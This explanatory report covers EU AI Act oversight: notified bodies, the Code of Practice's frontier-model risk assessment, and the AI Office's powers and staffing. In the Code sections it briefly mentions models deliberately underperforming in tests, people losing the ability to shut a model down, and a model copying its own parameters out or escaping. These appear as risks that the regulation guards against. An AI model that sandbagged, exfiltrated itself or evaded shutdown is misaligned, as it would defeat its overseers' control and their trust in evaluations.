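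The Commission can add, withdraw or move codes by delegated act as technology and scientific evidence develop. It could split AIH 0301 or classify agents more clearly. A new code would change which assessors may do the work, but it would not oblige them to test for anything outside the Act's requirements.

### AI inside regulated products

AI in an Annex I product goes through the procedure in that product's own law. Jacobs and colleagues compared the procedures in all these laws with Annex VII and found that many involve no audit of the manufacturer's quality management system. The original Article 43(3) left this gap open because it applied Annex VII's rules on examining documents, data and models, but not its audit.

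In toy-safety law, for example, one procedure has a notified body examine a specimen of the toy, after which the manufacturer makes sure that the rest of the production matches it. That works for a choking hazard, which will be the same in every unit. But if the toy contains AI that keeps learning from the children who use it, the assessor can learn little about its later behaviour from the specimen, and nobody outside the company would have checked how the company monitors and corrects the toy after sale.

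The Commission's Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would have added the missing audit but removed the rules on examining the AI system. Some product laws allow a procedure called Module H, in which the notified body approves and monitors the manufacturer's quality system without examining the product's design. Jacobs and colleagues warned that under the proposal an assessor using Module H could approve an AI product without testing the AI.

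In a position paper, BSI (2026) similarly objected that notified bodies would lose the ability to review and test the data behind AI in regulated products, so bias and gaps in the data might go unnoticed. It asked legislators to restore the deleted references to Annex VII.

The adopted Article 43(3) requires an assessment of the quality management system. It also applies Annex VII's provisions on data access, further tests and access to the model, as well as point 5, which requires the notified body to keep auditing the quality system after certification. The warning by Jacobs and colleagues concerns the proposal rather than the law now in force. Their article appeared on 17 July 2026, but the journal had accepted it in March.

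For medical devices, the two laws' checks form a single procedure. Team-NB points out that the Omnibus did not change this, and that the EU's medical device coordination group and AI Board had already confirmed it in joint guidance.

If a manufacturer lawfully chooses to rely on harmonised standards, no notified body takes part, and presumably no outsider makes either check. By August 2027, the Commission must adopt delegated acts that specify where a product law already gives at least as much protection as the AI Act. It can then limit the corresponding duties, including those on testing and quality management. The limits must not lower the overall level of protection, but their effect will depend largely on how the Commission compares, say, a quality system designed for making pressure vessels with one designed for monitoring software.

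### How many notified bodies there are

Article 35 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to keep a public, up-to-date list of the bodies notified under the Act and the activities they may perform. The Commission publishes such lists for EU product laws in its NANDO database. The rules on appointing notified bodies have applied since 2 August 2025, but member states have been slow to put them into practice.

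Each state was supposed to have designated its authorities by that date. A week beforehand, not all of them had formally done so, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU*. The Future of Life Institute (2026) found in June 2026 that the status of national authorities was clear in nine member states, partly clear in twelve and unclear in six. Austria had appointed neither a notifying authority nor a market surveillance authority. These figures cover both kinds of authority, so a state listed as partly clear may well have appointed its notifying authority. But Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reported that some states were late in appointing their notifying authorities.

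In its response to the Omnibus deal, Team-NB said that designation can begin only after the EU and the member states have adopted implementing rules, perhaps in early 2027. If that is right, few if any bodies will be designated under the Act before then. That would leave about a year and a half for states to designate notified bodies and for those bodies to assess products before the duties for Annex I systems begin in August 2028. Team-NB expects bottlenecks and "a failed implementation of the AI Act" for medical devices if policies do not change.

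The timetable is tighter for biometrics. The duties for Annex III systems begin on 2 December 2027, less than a year after Team-NB's estimated start. If the standards are still incomplete, a provider with a new face-recognition product would need a notified body that had completed designation in those few months.

A shortage of notified bodies would delay new products and major redesigns, but systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly. The effect is odd for a safety law, because an old system could stay on sale while a better one waited for an assessor.

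The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of products with digital elements, is having similar trouble. It also relies on notified bodies for some products, and its rules on appointing them took effect on 11 June 2026. By 8 September, NANDO listed none for the Act, according to cyberresilienceact.eu (2026), an independent guide to the law. The guide notes that each designation takes months.

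### The bridging rule

The legislators tried to save time by using assessors that are already designated. Under the amended Article 43(3), a body notified under one of the Section A product laws may assess the high-risk AI in those products, provided that its authority has checked its independence, impartiality, integrity and staff competence. The body must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The rule does not cover Annex III biometrics.

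BSI identified a weakness in this arrangement while it was still a proposal. When an authority approved a notified body for medical devices, it checked that the staff could assess medical devices, but not that they understood AI-specific risks, because the AI Act did not exist at the time. A strict reading of the condition on staff competence would therefore exclude many of the bodies that the rule is meant to help, while a loose one would let them assess AI based on a check of their competence in another field.

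The dates are also hard to reconcile. Recital 18 of the Omnibus, in the text published by the Future of Life Institute, describes the power to assess as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end in January 2028, six months before the duties for Annex I systems begin. A body that applied on the last permitted day might have to stop assessing AI until it was designated, just when manufacturers most needed it. However, Article 43(3) sets a deadline only for the application and does not state that the power ends on that day, so authorities may let bodies continue assessing after it.

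The Omnibus also lets a body apply once for designation under both the AI Act and a product law, but only where the product law provides for this. BSI doubts that the medical-device rules do. It wants authorities to treat the AI designation as an extension of an existing one and examine only the new skills. That is reasonable if they examine those skills thoroughly, since there is little point in checking the same firm's legal status and insurance twice.

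### The precedent of medical devices

The EU went through something similar recently, when it replaced its old medical-device directives with the Medical Device Regulation in April 2017. Existing notified bodies had to qualify again under stricter rules, and they did so gradually. The trade press announced new designations one by one, and GMP Publishing's *MDR* recorded Ireland's standards authority as the eleventh.

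The regulation was due to apply from May 2020, but the legislators postponed it by a year during the pandemic. In 2023 they extended the deadlines for many older devices to 2027 or 2028, largely because notified bodies could not certify them all in time and hospitals might have run out of equipment.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published that December, would simplify the medical-device rules and amend Annex I of the AI Act. The Omnibus kept medical devices in Section A of that annex, despite pressure to move them to Section B along with machinery.

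The task under the AI Act is smaller in that it affects only devices that contain high-risk AI, and the notified bodies already know the manufacturers and their products. But it is harder in that many assessors have to acquire new expertise, in competition with technology companies that pay well for it, whereas the medical-device assessors of 2017 had to do a familiar job under stricter rules.

### Commercial interests in the capacity debate

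Much of the evidence on capacity comes from the assessors, who have a financial stake. Team-NB warned in 2025 that a lack of notified bodies would "massively hinder" the application of the Act. Taylor reports that it also asked officials to use the existing appointment procedures and to consider compensating notified bodies for their rising costs. A shortage would strengthen the case for both requests, but the warning may still be right. Legislators blamed delays in the national frameworks when they postponed the high-risk duties, and the Future of Life Institute, which does not sell certificates, found many of the national authorities still unsettled.

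BSI opposed open-ended delay for similarly mixed reasons. It said it was already investing in AI expertise and that uncertainty about the dates would discourage such investment. This argument serves BSI's own interests but is also plausible, and the fixed dates in the final text at least let certifiers plan.

In the same paper, the company also called for third-party assessment to become a core part of the oversight of general-purpose AI, with notified bodies doing the technical work and the AI Office coordinating and enforcing. The company, which would be paid for the assessments, cited its long experience of independent assessment and the AI Office's limited resources.

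BSI based this request on a provision about high-risk systems under the AI Office's supervision. In the adopted version, the Commission must have notified bodies assess any of these systems that need third-party certification. The systems are finished products, such as emotion-recognition software that a company has built on its own general-purpose model. The provision does not give notified bodies a role in assessing the model itself.

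## Frontier models: the developer's own risk assessment and the Code of Practice

Developers of frontier models also assess their own products, and need no notified body, certificate or approval before release. Unlike providers of hiring tools, they have a standing duty to a central regulator. They must notify the Commission of the model and, if they follow the Code of Practice, send the AI Office a written case that the model's risks are acceptable.

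### What Articles 53 and 55 require

Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models of every size to prepare technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The technical documentation matters most for risk because the AI Office can demand it. Developers of free and open-source models may be exempt from some of these duties, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that open-source models with systemic risk are also subject to the heavier rules.

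Those heavier rules are in Article 55, whose text is in SpringLex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024). The developer must:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use;
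- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

Developers of models released before these duties took effect in August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A developer must notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk while still developing it. The Commission must publish a list of these models and keep it up to date, as Taylor Wessing explains.

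Article 55 names no dangerous capability and sets no limit on acceptable risk. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) provides the detail in ten commitments, which bind only the companies that sign.

### From the framework to the decision to release

A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how the company will assess and reduce systemic risk in all its models. The framework must set out the criteria for accepting a risk, the safeguards each level of risk requires, and who is responsible for what within the company. It must also estimate when the company will build a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached. The company must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. It then has five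 business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

The next step is to identify the model's risks. Every signatory must examine four of them:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:** the model could make attacks or accidents much easier to cause, or much more harmful.
- **Loss of control:** people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
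- **Cyber offence:** the model could enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model could help someone strategically distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

The developer must also look for other systemic risks, such as major accidents, damage to democratic processes or concentration of power. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm might happen. The developer's assessment therefore has a specific place for the weapons knowledge that a hiring company's assessment would miss.

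The developer then analyses each risk. If its new model is much better at laboratory biology than the last one, for example, the developer gathers background information, such as what people can already learn from rival models and published papers. It tests the model, works out the steps someone could take to carry out an attack with the model's help, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Under the Code, the estimate can be expressed in numbers or in words, such as an "unlikely" probability combined with a "high" impact.

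The rules require testers to try to bring out the model's full abilities, putting in at least as much effort as the people who might misuse it. Testers must also minimise the risk that the model deliberately underperforms (sandbagging), and do some open-ended testing to look for behaviour nobody predicted. In the biology case, they might remove the model's trained refusals, give it search tools, and compare how well volunteers plan an experiment with and without its help.

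Unlike Annex VI, which covers high-risk systems, the Code describes the testers' qualifications. A suitable team combines technical skill with knowledge of the hazard. The Code lists a relevant PhD, a published evaluation method or three years' work in the field as indications of this expertise.

After the analysis, the developer decides whether the risks are acceptable. For each of the four risks above, it must have defined measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one above the level the model has reached. For any other risk, it can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. It must also leave a safety margin for weak tests, later gains in capability and safeguards that fail.

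The biology tier might cover models that give a graduate substantial help in recreating a known pathogen. The developer could still release a model in that tier, provided it concludes that safeguards, such as filters on questions and answers or access only for vetted users, make the remaining risk acceptable. Otherwise, the developer must hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

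The Code sets no maximum level of risk. The developer writes the criteria, applies them and decides whether the model meets them. It must explain to the AI Office why its criteria are good enough, but the Code does not require the AI Office to agree before the model is released.

A developer must also protect the model from theft. Its security must be designed to protect against insiders, a criminal group of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend, and any other attackers the developer expects. The insiders include the model itself, which might try to copy its own parameters out of the company's systems. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one that anyone can already download.

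### Responsibility inside the company

The Code requires developers to assign four kinds of responsibility: overseeing the management of systemic risk, managing the risk day to day, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. A developer can meet this requirement by following a model arrangement in the Code, in which at least one executive monitors risk without also running research or product development, and an internal audit function reports to a supervisory board or similar body. The Code requires outside assurance only "as appropriate".

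These provisions have proved hard to interpret. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal analysis with a checklist for companies. It concentrates on the four responsibilities because they most needed clarification.

### The Model Report and incident reports

The developer must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also include all evaluation results relevant to the risks, explain how the developer obtained them, and supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The samples are useful because an average score can hide a faulty test that a reader may spot in the raw answers.

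A developer can submit the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith. The developer must then immediately send an interim report explaining why it is proceeding and describing any material changes to the wider risk landscape. The evaluation results can reach the AI Office after the model is already in use.

The developer must update the report if something materially undermines its justification, such as a serious incident or a new tool that makes the model more capable. If the developer plans the change, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. It must also send an update for each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, will be replaced by a more capable one within a month, or qualifies as comparably safe under the exemption described below.

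The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm, and runs from the day the developer learns that its model was involved.

| Harm the model caused or probably caused | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model or its own escape | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
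| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

While an incident remains unresolved, the developer reports again at least every four weeks. It submits a final report, including an analysis of the cause, within 60 days after the incident is resolved. Near misses have no separate deadline, but a near miss may require the developer to update the Model Report.

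A developer should run lighter tests throughout a model's life and must stop developing or using a model whose risks it finds unacceptable, but the full assessment and the report are due only when it places the model on the market. A company could therefore use a powerful model internally for some time before the AI Office received a report on it. ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* criticises the Code for failing to address the risks of internal models. This criticism is slightly too strong, given the lighter tests and the security rules, but there is a gap in reporting.

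### When an outside evaluator must test the model

Independent external evaluators, as well as the developer's own team, must test the model for each systemic risk before release and whenever a full reassessment becomes necessary. The Code defines these evaluators as people or organisations that have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and whose conclusions it does not control. They need significant expertise in the risk and experience of evaluating models. They must also have suitable information security and agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see.

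There are two exemptions. One applies if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to the risk in question. It is meant for cases such as a small, cheap version of a model that has already been through the process. The developer has to meet three conditions:

1. It does not reasonably foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible error or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
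3. It knows of no other difference that could materially increase the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to suspect an increase.

The reference model must either have completed the Code's full assessment, with a Model Report to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. The developer must also know the model's characteristics well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A model that predates the Code can therefore serve as a reference without going through the Code's assessment, though this matters less each year because new frontier models soon outscore old ones.

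The Code has no explicit rule on whether a model that was itself exempted can be the reference for the next one. Its requirement of a "full" assessment suggests that it cannot. That is also the safer reading, since a series of minor gains could otherwise add up to a large one without any outside test.

The other exemption applies if the developer searches early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notifies those it identifies, but still fails to appoint one. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exemption is understandable while there are few qualified evaluators, but it removes the outside check in the fields where expertise is scarcest.

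The developer decides whether an exemption applies. It must justify the decision in the Model Report, and the AI Office can question the decision afterwards. But if the developer sends an interim report first, it can leave the justification for the full report, so the AI Office may not see it until after the model is released.

Evaluators who take part must get adequate access, information, time and resources. Where appropriate, access includes the model's internal activity, its written reasoning (the "chain of thought") and a version with the fewest safeguards, such as one that answers dangerous questions. This access is much broader than under Annex VII, which lets a notified body obtain the trained model only as a last resort. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of appropriate time for most risks and methods, not as a fixed minimum. The developer may not store or analyse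 the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without their express permission.

After release, the developer must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its chain of thought where there is one, and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. It must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators. It may not retaliate against those who follow basic rules of conduct, and it can ordinarily delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. The only exemption from this rule is for comparably safe models, so a developer cannot avoid it by reporting that its search for evaluators failed.

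### What signing the Code achieves

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, but signing it does not prove compliance. Recital 41 of the EU's Omnibus regulation states that such codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The legislators therefore saw no need for the Commission to approve codes through a formal legal act and removed its power to do so.

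A signatory can cite the Code as evidence of compliance, but the AI Office does not have to presume that the company complies. Recital 41 rules out that presumption. Commentators have sometimes described the Code's effect differently. *Regulating AI Agents*, published in March 2026, four months before the Omnibus, says that compliance with the Code provides a presumption of conformity.

A September 2026 copy of the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Many of the other signatories, such as the Italian telecoms company Fastweb, are unlikely to have a model that the chapter covers. The AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories to help them apply the Code consistently.

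Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the Code's list of signatories. Meta is the most prominent of the large developers outside the Code (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). When the Code appeared, the law firm Perkins Coie reported that an unnamed leading developer had declined to sign, citing legal uncertainty and duties that the developer believed went beyond the Act. Developers that refuse to sign can still have a safety policy. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) includes a framework that Meta published in July 2025.

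A company that has not signed the Code must still comply with *Article 55*. The article requires it to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. According to Christoph, the Commission says in its guidelines that it will place more trust in signatories and that other companies should expect more numerous and more detailed requests for information.

In practice the Code may become the standard for all developers, whether or not they sign it. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, had first-hand experience of the AI Office's first formal requests. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, he concludes that the office expects companies either to sign the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If so, refusing to sign mainly changes how a company documents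 its compliance.

### How good the developers' frameworks are

There appears to be no published study that scores developers' frameworks and Model Reports against the Code. Outsiders would struggle to produce one because the full Model Reports go to the AI Office, and developers need to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Companies have described their own compliance. Daws (2026), for example, reported OpenAI's account in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. Independent evidence comes from studies of related questions.

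*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* compared documents from more than a dozen companies with an earlier draft of the Code. For most measures, it found relevant passages from at least five companies. This suggests that the drafters mostly asked for practices that some companies already claimed to follow, but it does not show that the companies followed them. The study expressly makes no finding on legal compliance.

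*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on how each company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. It used 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, and many commitments were so vague that a reader could not predict what the company would do or determine later whether it had done it.

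The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had since published fuller versions of those frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. But it found that the frameworks sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority.

Of these three weaknesses, only the last plainly conflicts with the Code, which requires clear responsibilities. The Code accepts qualitative estimates of risk, though risk tiers must be measurable. It requires developers to have outsiders test the model, but an outside audit of whether the company follows its own framework is optional.

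The 2026 AI Safety Index graded nine companies in six categories: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. It used public data and information from the companies, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that the best grade was a C+. The table shows the three highest and three lowest scores beside the Commission's list of signatories.

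| Company | Index score | Signed the Safety and Security chapter? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Yes (Google) |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | Yes |

Whether a company has signed the Code is evidently a poor guide to its score. The scores don't measure compliance either, because several categories go beyond the Code, and a company that publishes little will tend to score badly even if it sends the AI Office a thorough report.

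According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outside assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks remain limited, partly because most frameworks are recent, little information is public, and no standardised external audits exist. The AI Office is therefore better placed than any researcher to determine whether companies follow their frameworks.

### Who should set the thresholds

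Part of the case for leaving so much to developers is that they trained the model, can inspect it at every stage and employ many of the people who know how to test it. A regulator's list of required tests could also be out of date before it took effect. In a talk, *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos of the non-profit SaferAI described the Code as "very outcome focused", which leaves room for better methods. Anthropic welcomed the Code's flexibility when it announced that it would sign.

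The defenders fear that rules fixed in law will become outdated, as the Act's compute threshold is becoming. The Code instead requires developers to keep up with the "state of the art", which it defines as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology. That standard should rise as testing improves, without a new law.

ALLAI objects that the developer decides which systemic risks are acceptable. It argues that this leaves too much room for interpretation and could weaken the case for rigorous safeguards. It also thinks the Code's final text relied heavily on existing corporate practice. Anthropic's announcement supports this somewhat, since it describes the Code's frameworks as building on the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Borrowing from the companies that had thought hardest about the problem was sensible, but it gave them a large influence on the rules they are judged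 by.

Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that developers decide what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. The claim about disclosure is overstated for signatories of the Code of Practice, who must justify their acceptance criteria to the AI Office and keep a record of key decisions for it to inspect. It is stronger for disclosure to the public, which sees at most a summary.

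The defence is stronger for letting developers choose their methods than for letting them decide how much risk is acceptable. A developer may well know best how to measure whether its model helps someone produce a pathogen. That knowledge does not entitle it to decide how large a chance of an epidemic other people should bear, and it profits from deciding that the chance is small enough. Aviation and nuclear regulators address this with explicit limits on risk, which frontier developers' frameworks typically lack, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes.

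A public limit on the probability of mass death would go out of date more slowly than a list of tests, because the tolerable probability does not change with each new model. It would be hard to apply, however, because nobody has the kind of long records for AI-assisted pandemics that engineers use to estimate how often an aircraft part fails. A developer could also appear to meet the limit by using an optimistic estimate. These problems are a good reason not to rely on a number alone, but a weaker reason to let each company choose its own limit, because the company's decision would depend on the same uncertain estimates.

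Developers can also change the limits they set. In July 2026, Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported on a third-party review which found that leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. Under the Code, a signatory can still rewrite its acceptance criteria, but it must record how and why it changed the framework, keep the framework at least state of the art, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it.

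## The AI Office: powers, staff and technical expertise

The AI Office has sole authority to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). National authorities supervise most AI systems, but not the models inside them. The AI Office is therefore the only public body that can use the Act to challenge a frontier developer's conclusion that its own model is safe enough to release. How well it enforces the rules will depend largely on its staff, because it needs people who can test models and interpret the results.

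### From a request for information to a recall

Under Article 91, the AI Office can require the provider of any general-purpose model to hand over technical documentation, a summary of the training data, the Model Report and other evidence of compliance. The office would normally start with such a request if it doubted a developer's claim that, for example, a new model gives no meaningful help to someone trying to recreate a pathogen. It might ask for the complete results of the biology tests and an account of how the testers tried to get round the model's refusals. The office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler.

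If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also go straight to an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It can appoint independent experts, including members of that panel, to do the testing, and it can demand access to the model through an API (the interface that customers' software uses) or other technical means, including source code.

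Article 92 does not specify which version of the model the developer must provide. In the pathogen example, testers who could query only the public version would mostly measure how well its refusals work and would learn little about what the model can do without them. The Code of Practice gives external evaluators a version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate, but the AI Office may have to argue for one.

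The AI Office's strongest powers are in Article 93, which lets it order a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". A suspicion based on the developer's paperwork would not be enough, for example, to demand better filters on biology questions. Oddly, the article does not set this condition for recalling a model, which is more drastic, though a court would presumably expect evidence for that too.

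A recall also works much better when a model runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer can switch it off. Once the developer has published the model's parameters, it cannot retrieve the copies that other people have downloaded. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026) reported that the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, billed as the largest model with published parameters, in July 2026. Most of the useful checking of such models has to happen before release.

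The office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its tests and safeguards before demanding access or ordering measures. If the developer offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, in which a company can end an investigation by promising to change its behaviour. The procedure can avoid years of litigation, but the office needs enough technical knowledge to tell useful commitments from vague ones.

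Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, ignores a request or an order, or denies access to its model. The ceiling is 3% of worldwide turnover, which Christoph estimates would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. This is lower than the 4% under the EU's data protection law and the 6% under the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and search engines. But the Commission imposes these fines itself, which avoids the uneven enforcement that Christoph sees among the national data protection authorities.

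### The scientific panel

The Act created a panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office and warn it of dangers. The Commission invited applications in June 2025 (European Commission, *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*, 2025) and appointed the 60 members on 1 June 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) lists their fields as frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing, industry and societal impact. Members serve for two years and can serve again.

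The panel's most important power is the qualified alert under Article 90. According to Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel can issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk but the Commission has not classified it that way. A simple majority must approve the alert, which names a contact at the provider and gives the facts and the reasons for concern.

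After an alert, the AI Office may request information, evaluate the model or order measures. The Commission may also designate the model as having systemic risk, which brings the heavier duties of Article 55. This could matter for a model trained with less computing power than the Act's threshold but unusually good at tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. The alert does not oblige the office to act, but the panel publishes its opinions and recommendations, so ignoring them without an explanation would be awkward for the office.

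The panel needs evidence to issue a good alert, and developers hold much of it. If at least a third of its members (20 people) agree, the panel can ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer, but the AI Office can refuse. The panel might then have to rely on published papers and its members' own experiments.

The membership rules are a compromise between expertise and representation. The panel must include at least one expert from each EU country and each associated country of the European Economic Area, such as Norway, and no more than three from any one country. This ties about half of the seats to nationality, which could weaken the panel in a field where few people have the relevant knowledge. At least 80% of the members must come from these countries, which leaves up to 12 seats for experts from elsewhere. Those experts include Adam Gleave from the UK and Cassidy Nelson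 from Australia, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026).

Members must not have conflicts of interest with AI providers, and each publishes a declaration of interests. The Commission pays them as advisers for particular tasks, so they add much more to the office's knowledge than to its daily capacity.

The AI Office also has a Lead Scientific Adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, whose work includes model testing and evaluation. The European Commission announced his appointment in August 2026 in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Applications for the post had closed in December 2024, according to Transformer's autumn 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The post was apparently vacant for the whole first year in which the Act's duties on general-purpose models applied.

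### AI systems that the office supervises itself

The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office a second job, supervising certain AI systems. Under the amended Article 75, it alone supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model if the same company, or another company in the same group, developed both. An example is a chatbot that a frontier developer builds on its own model. The office also supervises AI systems that are, or are part of, very large online platforms or search engines. The Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*), so ChatGPT appears to qualify on both grounds.

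National authorities keep some systems even if one company made both the system and the model:

- AI related to the regulated products in Annex I;
- AI for critical infrastructure;
- certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions;
- AI for the administration of justice.

These exceptions do not apply to AI in very large platforms and search engines.

The office's powers over AI systems are in some respects wider than its powers over models. Under the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, officials investigating AI systems can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and seal its offices. They can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that obstructs them, and recover the cost of their work from one that broke the rules. For models, Articles 91 to 93 contain no right to enter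 a developer's premises, and Article 101 provides for no daily penalties. The difference in search powers is strange, because the model is the more dangerous part of a system such as a chatbot. It matters less in practice than it appears to, because most frontier developers keep their researchers and computers outside the EU.

Supervising chatbots will also take up staff time. Anyone can complain to the office about these systems. A national authority with good reason to suspect a breach can ask the office to investigate, and the office must announce within four months whether it will act. Much of this work will concern matters that have little to do with catastrophic risk, such as missing labels on AI-generated images.

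If one of these systems needs a third-party conformity assessment before sale, Article 75 makes the AI Office responsible for the assessment, but a notified body carries it out on the Commission's behalf. The provider pays the notified body directly, and the Commission can withdraw the task immediately if the body does it badly.

The exceptions suggest that very few systems are likely to need such an assessment, though the law contains no figure. Where one company made both the model and the system, the exceptions remove Annex I products, leaving biometric systems as the only ones that may need a notified body. Even the providers of those systems will be able to assess themselves once the harmonised standards are complete. A large platform could in theory contain an Annex I product, such as a medical diagnosis tool inside a search engine, but this would be unusual.

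### How many people enforce the rules

Published figures for the AI Office's staff range from 36 to 145, mostly because they count different people. When the Commission announced the office in May 2024, it planned for more than 140 employees, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140*. The Future of Life Institute's *Why work at the EU AI Office?* describes the plan as 60 existing Commission staff and 80 new hires by the end of 2025.

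In late July, the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance, according to a Commission official quoted by Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. This is the most detailed count. About a month earlier, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, had given Parliament rounder numbers, which Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported a combined total for the safety and compliance teams.

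| Date | Whole office | AI safety unit | Regulation and compliance unit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | More than 140 (planned) | | | Law Society of Ireland |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | | | Transformer |
| June 2026 | More than 140 | More than 40 | | Pisonero Hernández |
| 28 July 2026 | | 36 | | The Next Web |
| 30 July 2026 | 145 | 38 | 34 | Soares |
| About 1 August 2026 | | 71 with the compliance unit | 71 with the safety unit | Politis |
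| September 2026 | | About 40 | | *New York Times*, cited by Uuk |

Only about half of the AI Office's employees work in the two units that enforce the Act. The other four units deal with robotics research, innovation policy, "AI for Societal Good" and health, according to the European Commission's page *European AI Office*. After May 2026, that page still gave the total staff as "more than 125", which was true but out of date. The newer total of 145 includes many employees who do not monitor frontier developers.

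The small differences between 36, 38 and "over 40" for the safety unit are harder to explain. People may have joined or left between the counts, or some counts may include staff on loan. The unit is small for its task whichever count is right. If 38 people divided their time equally among the Code of Practice's four named risks, each risk would have fewer than ten people, and the developers they have to watch include several of the world's richest companies.

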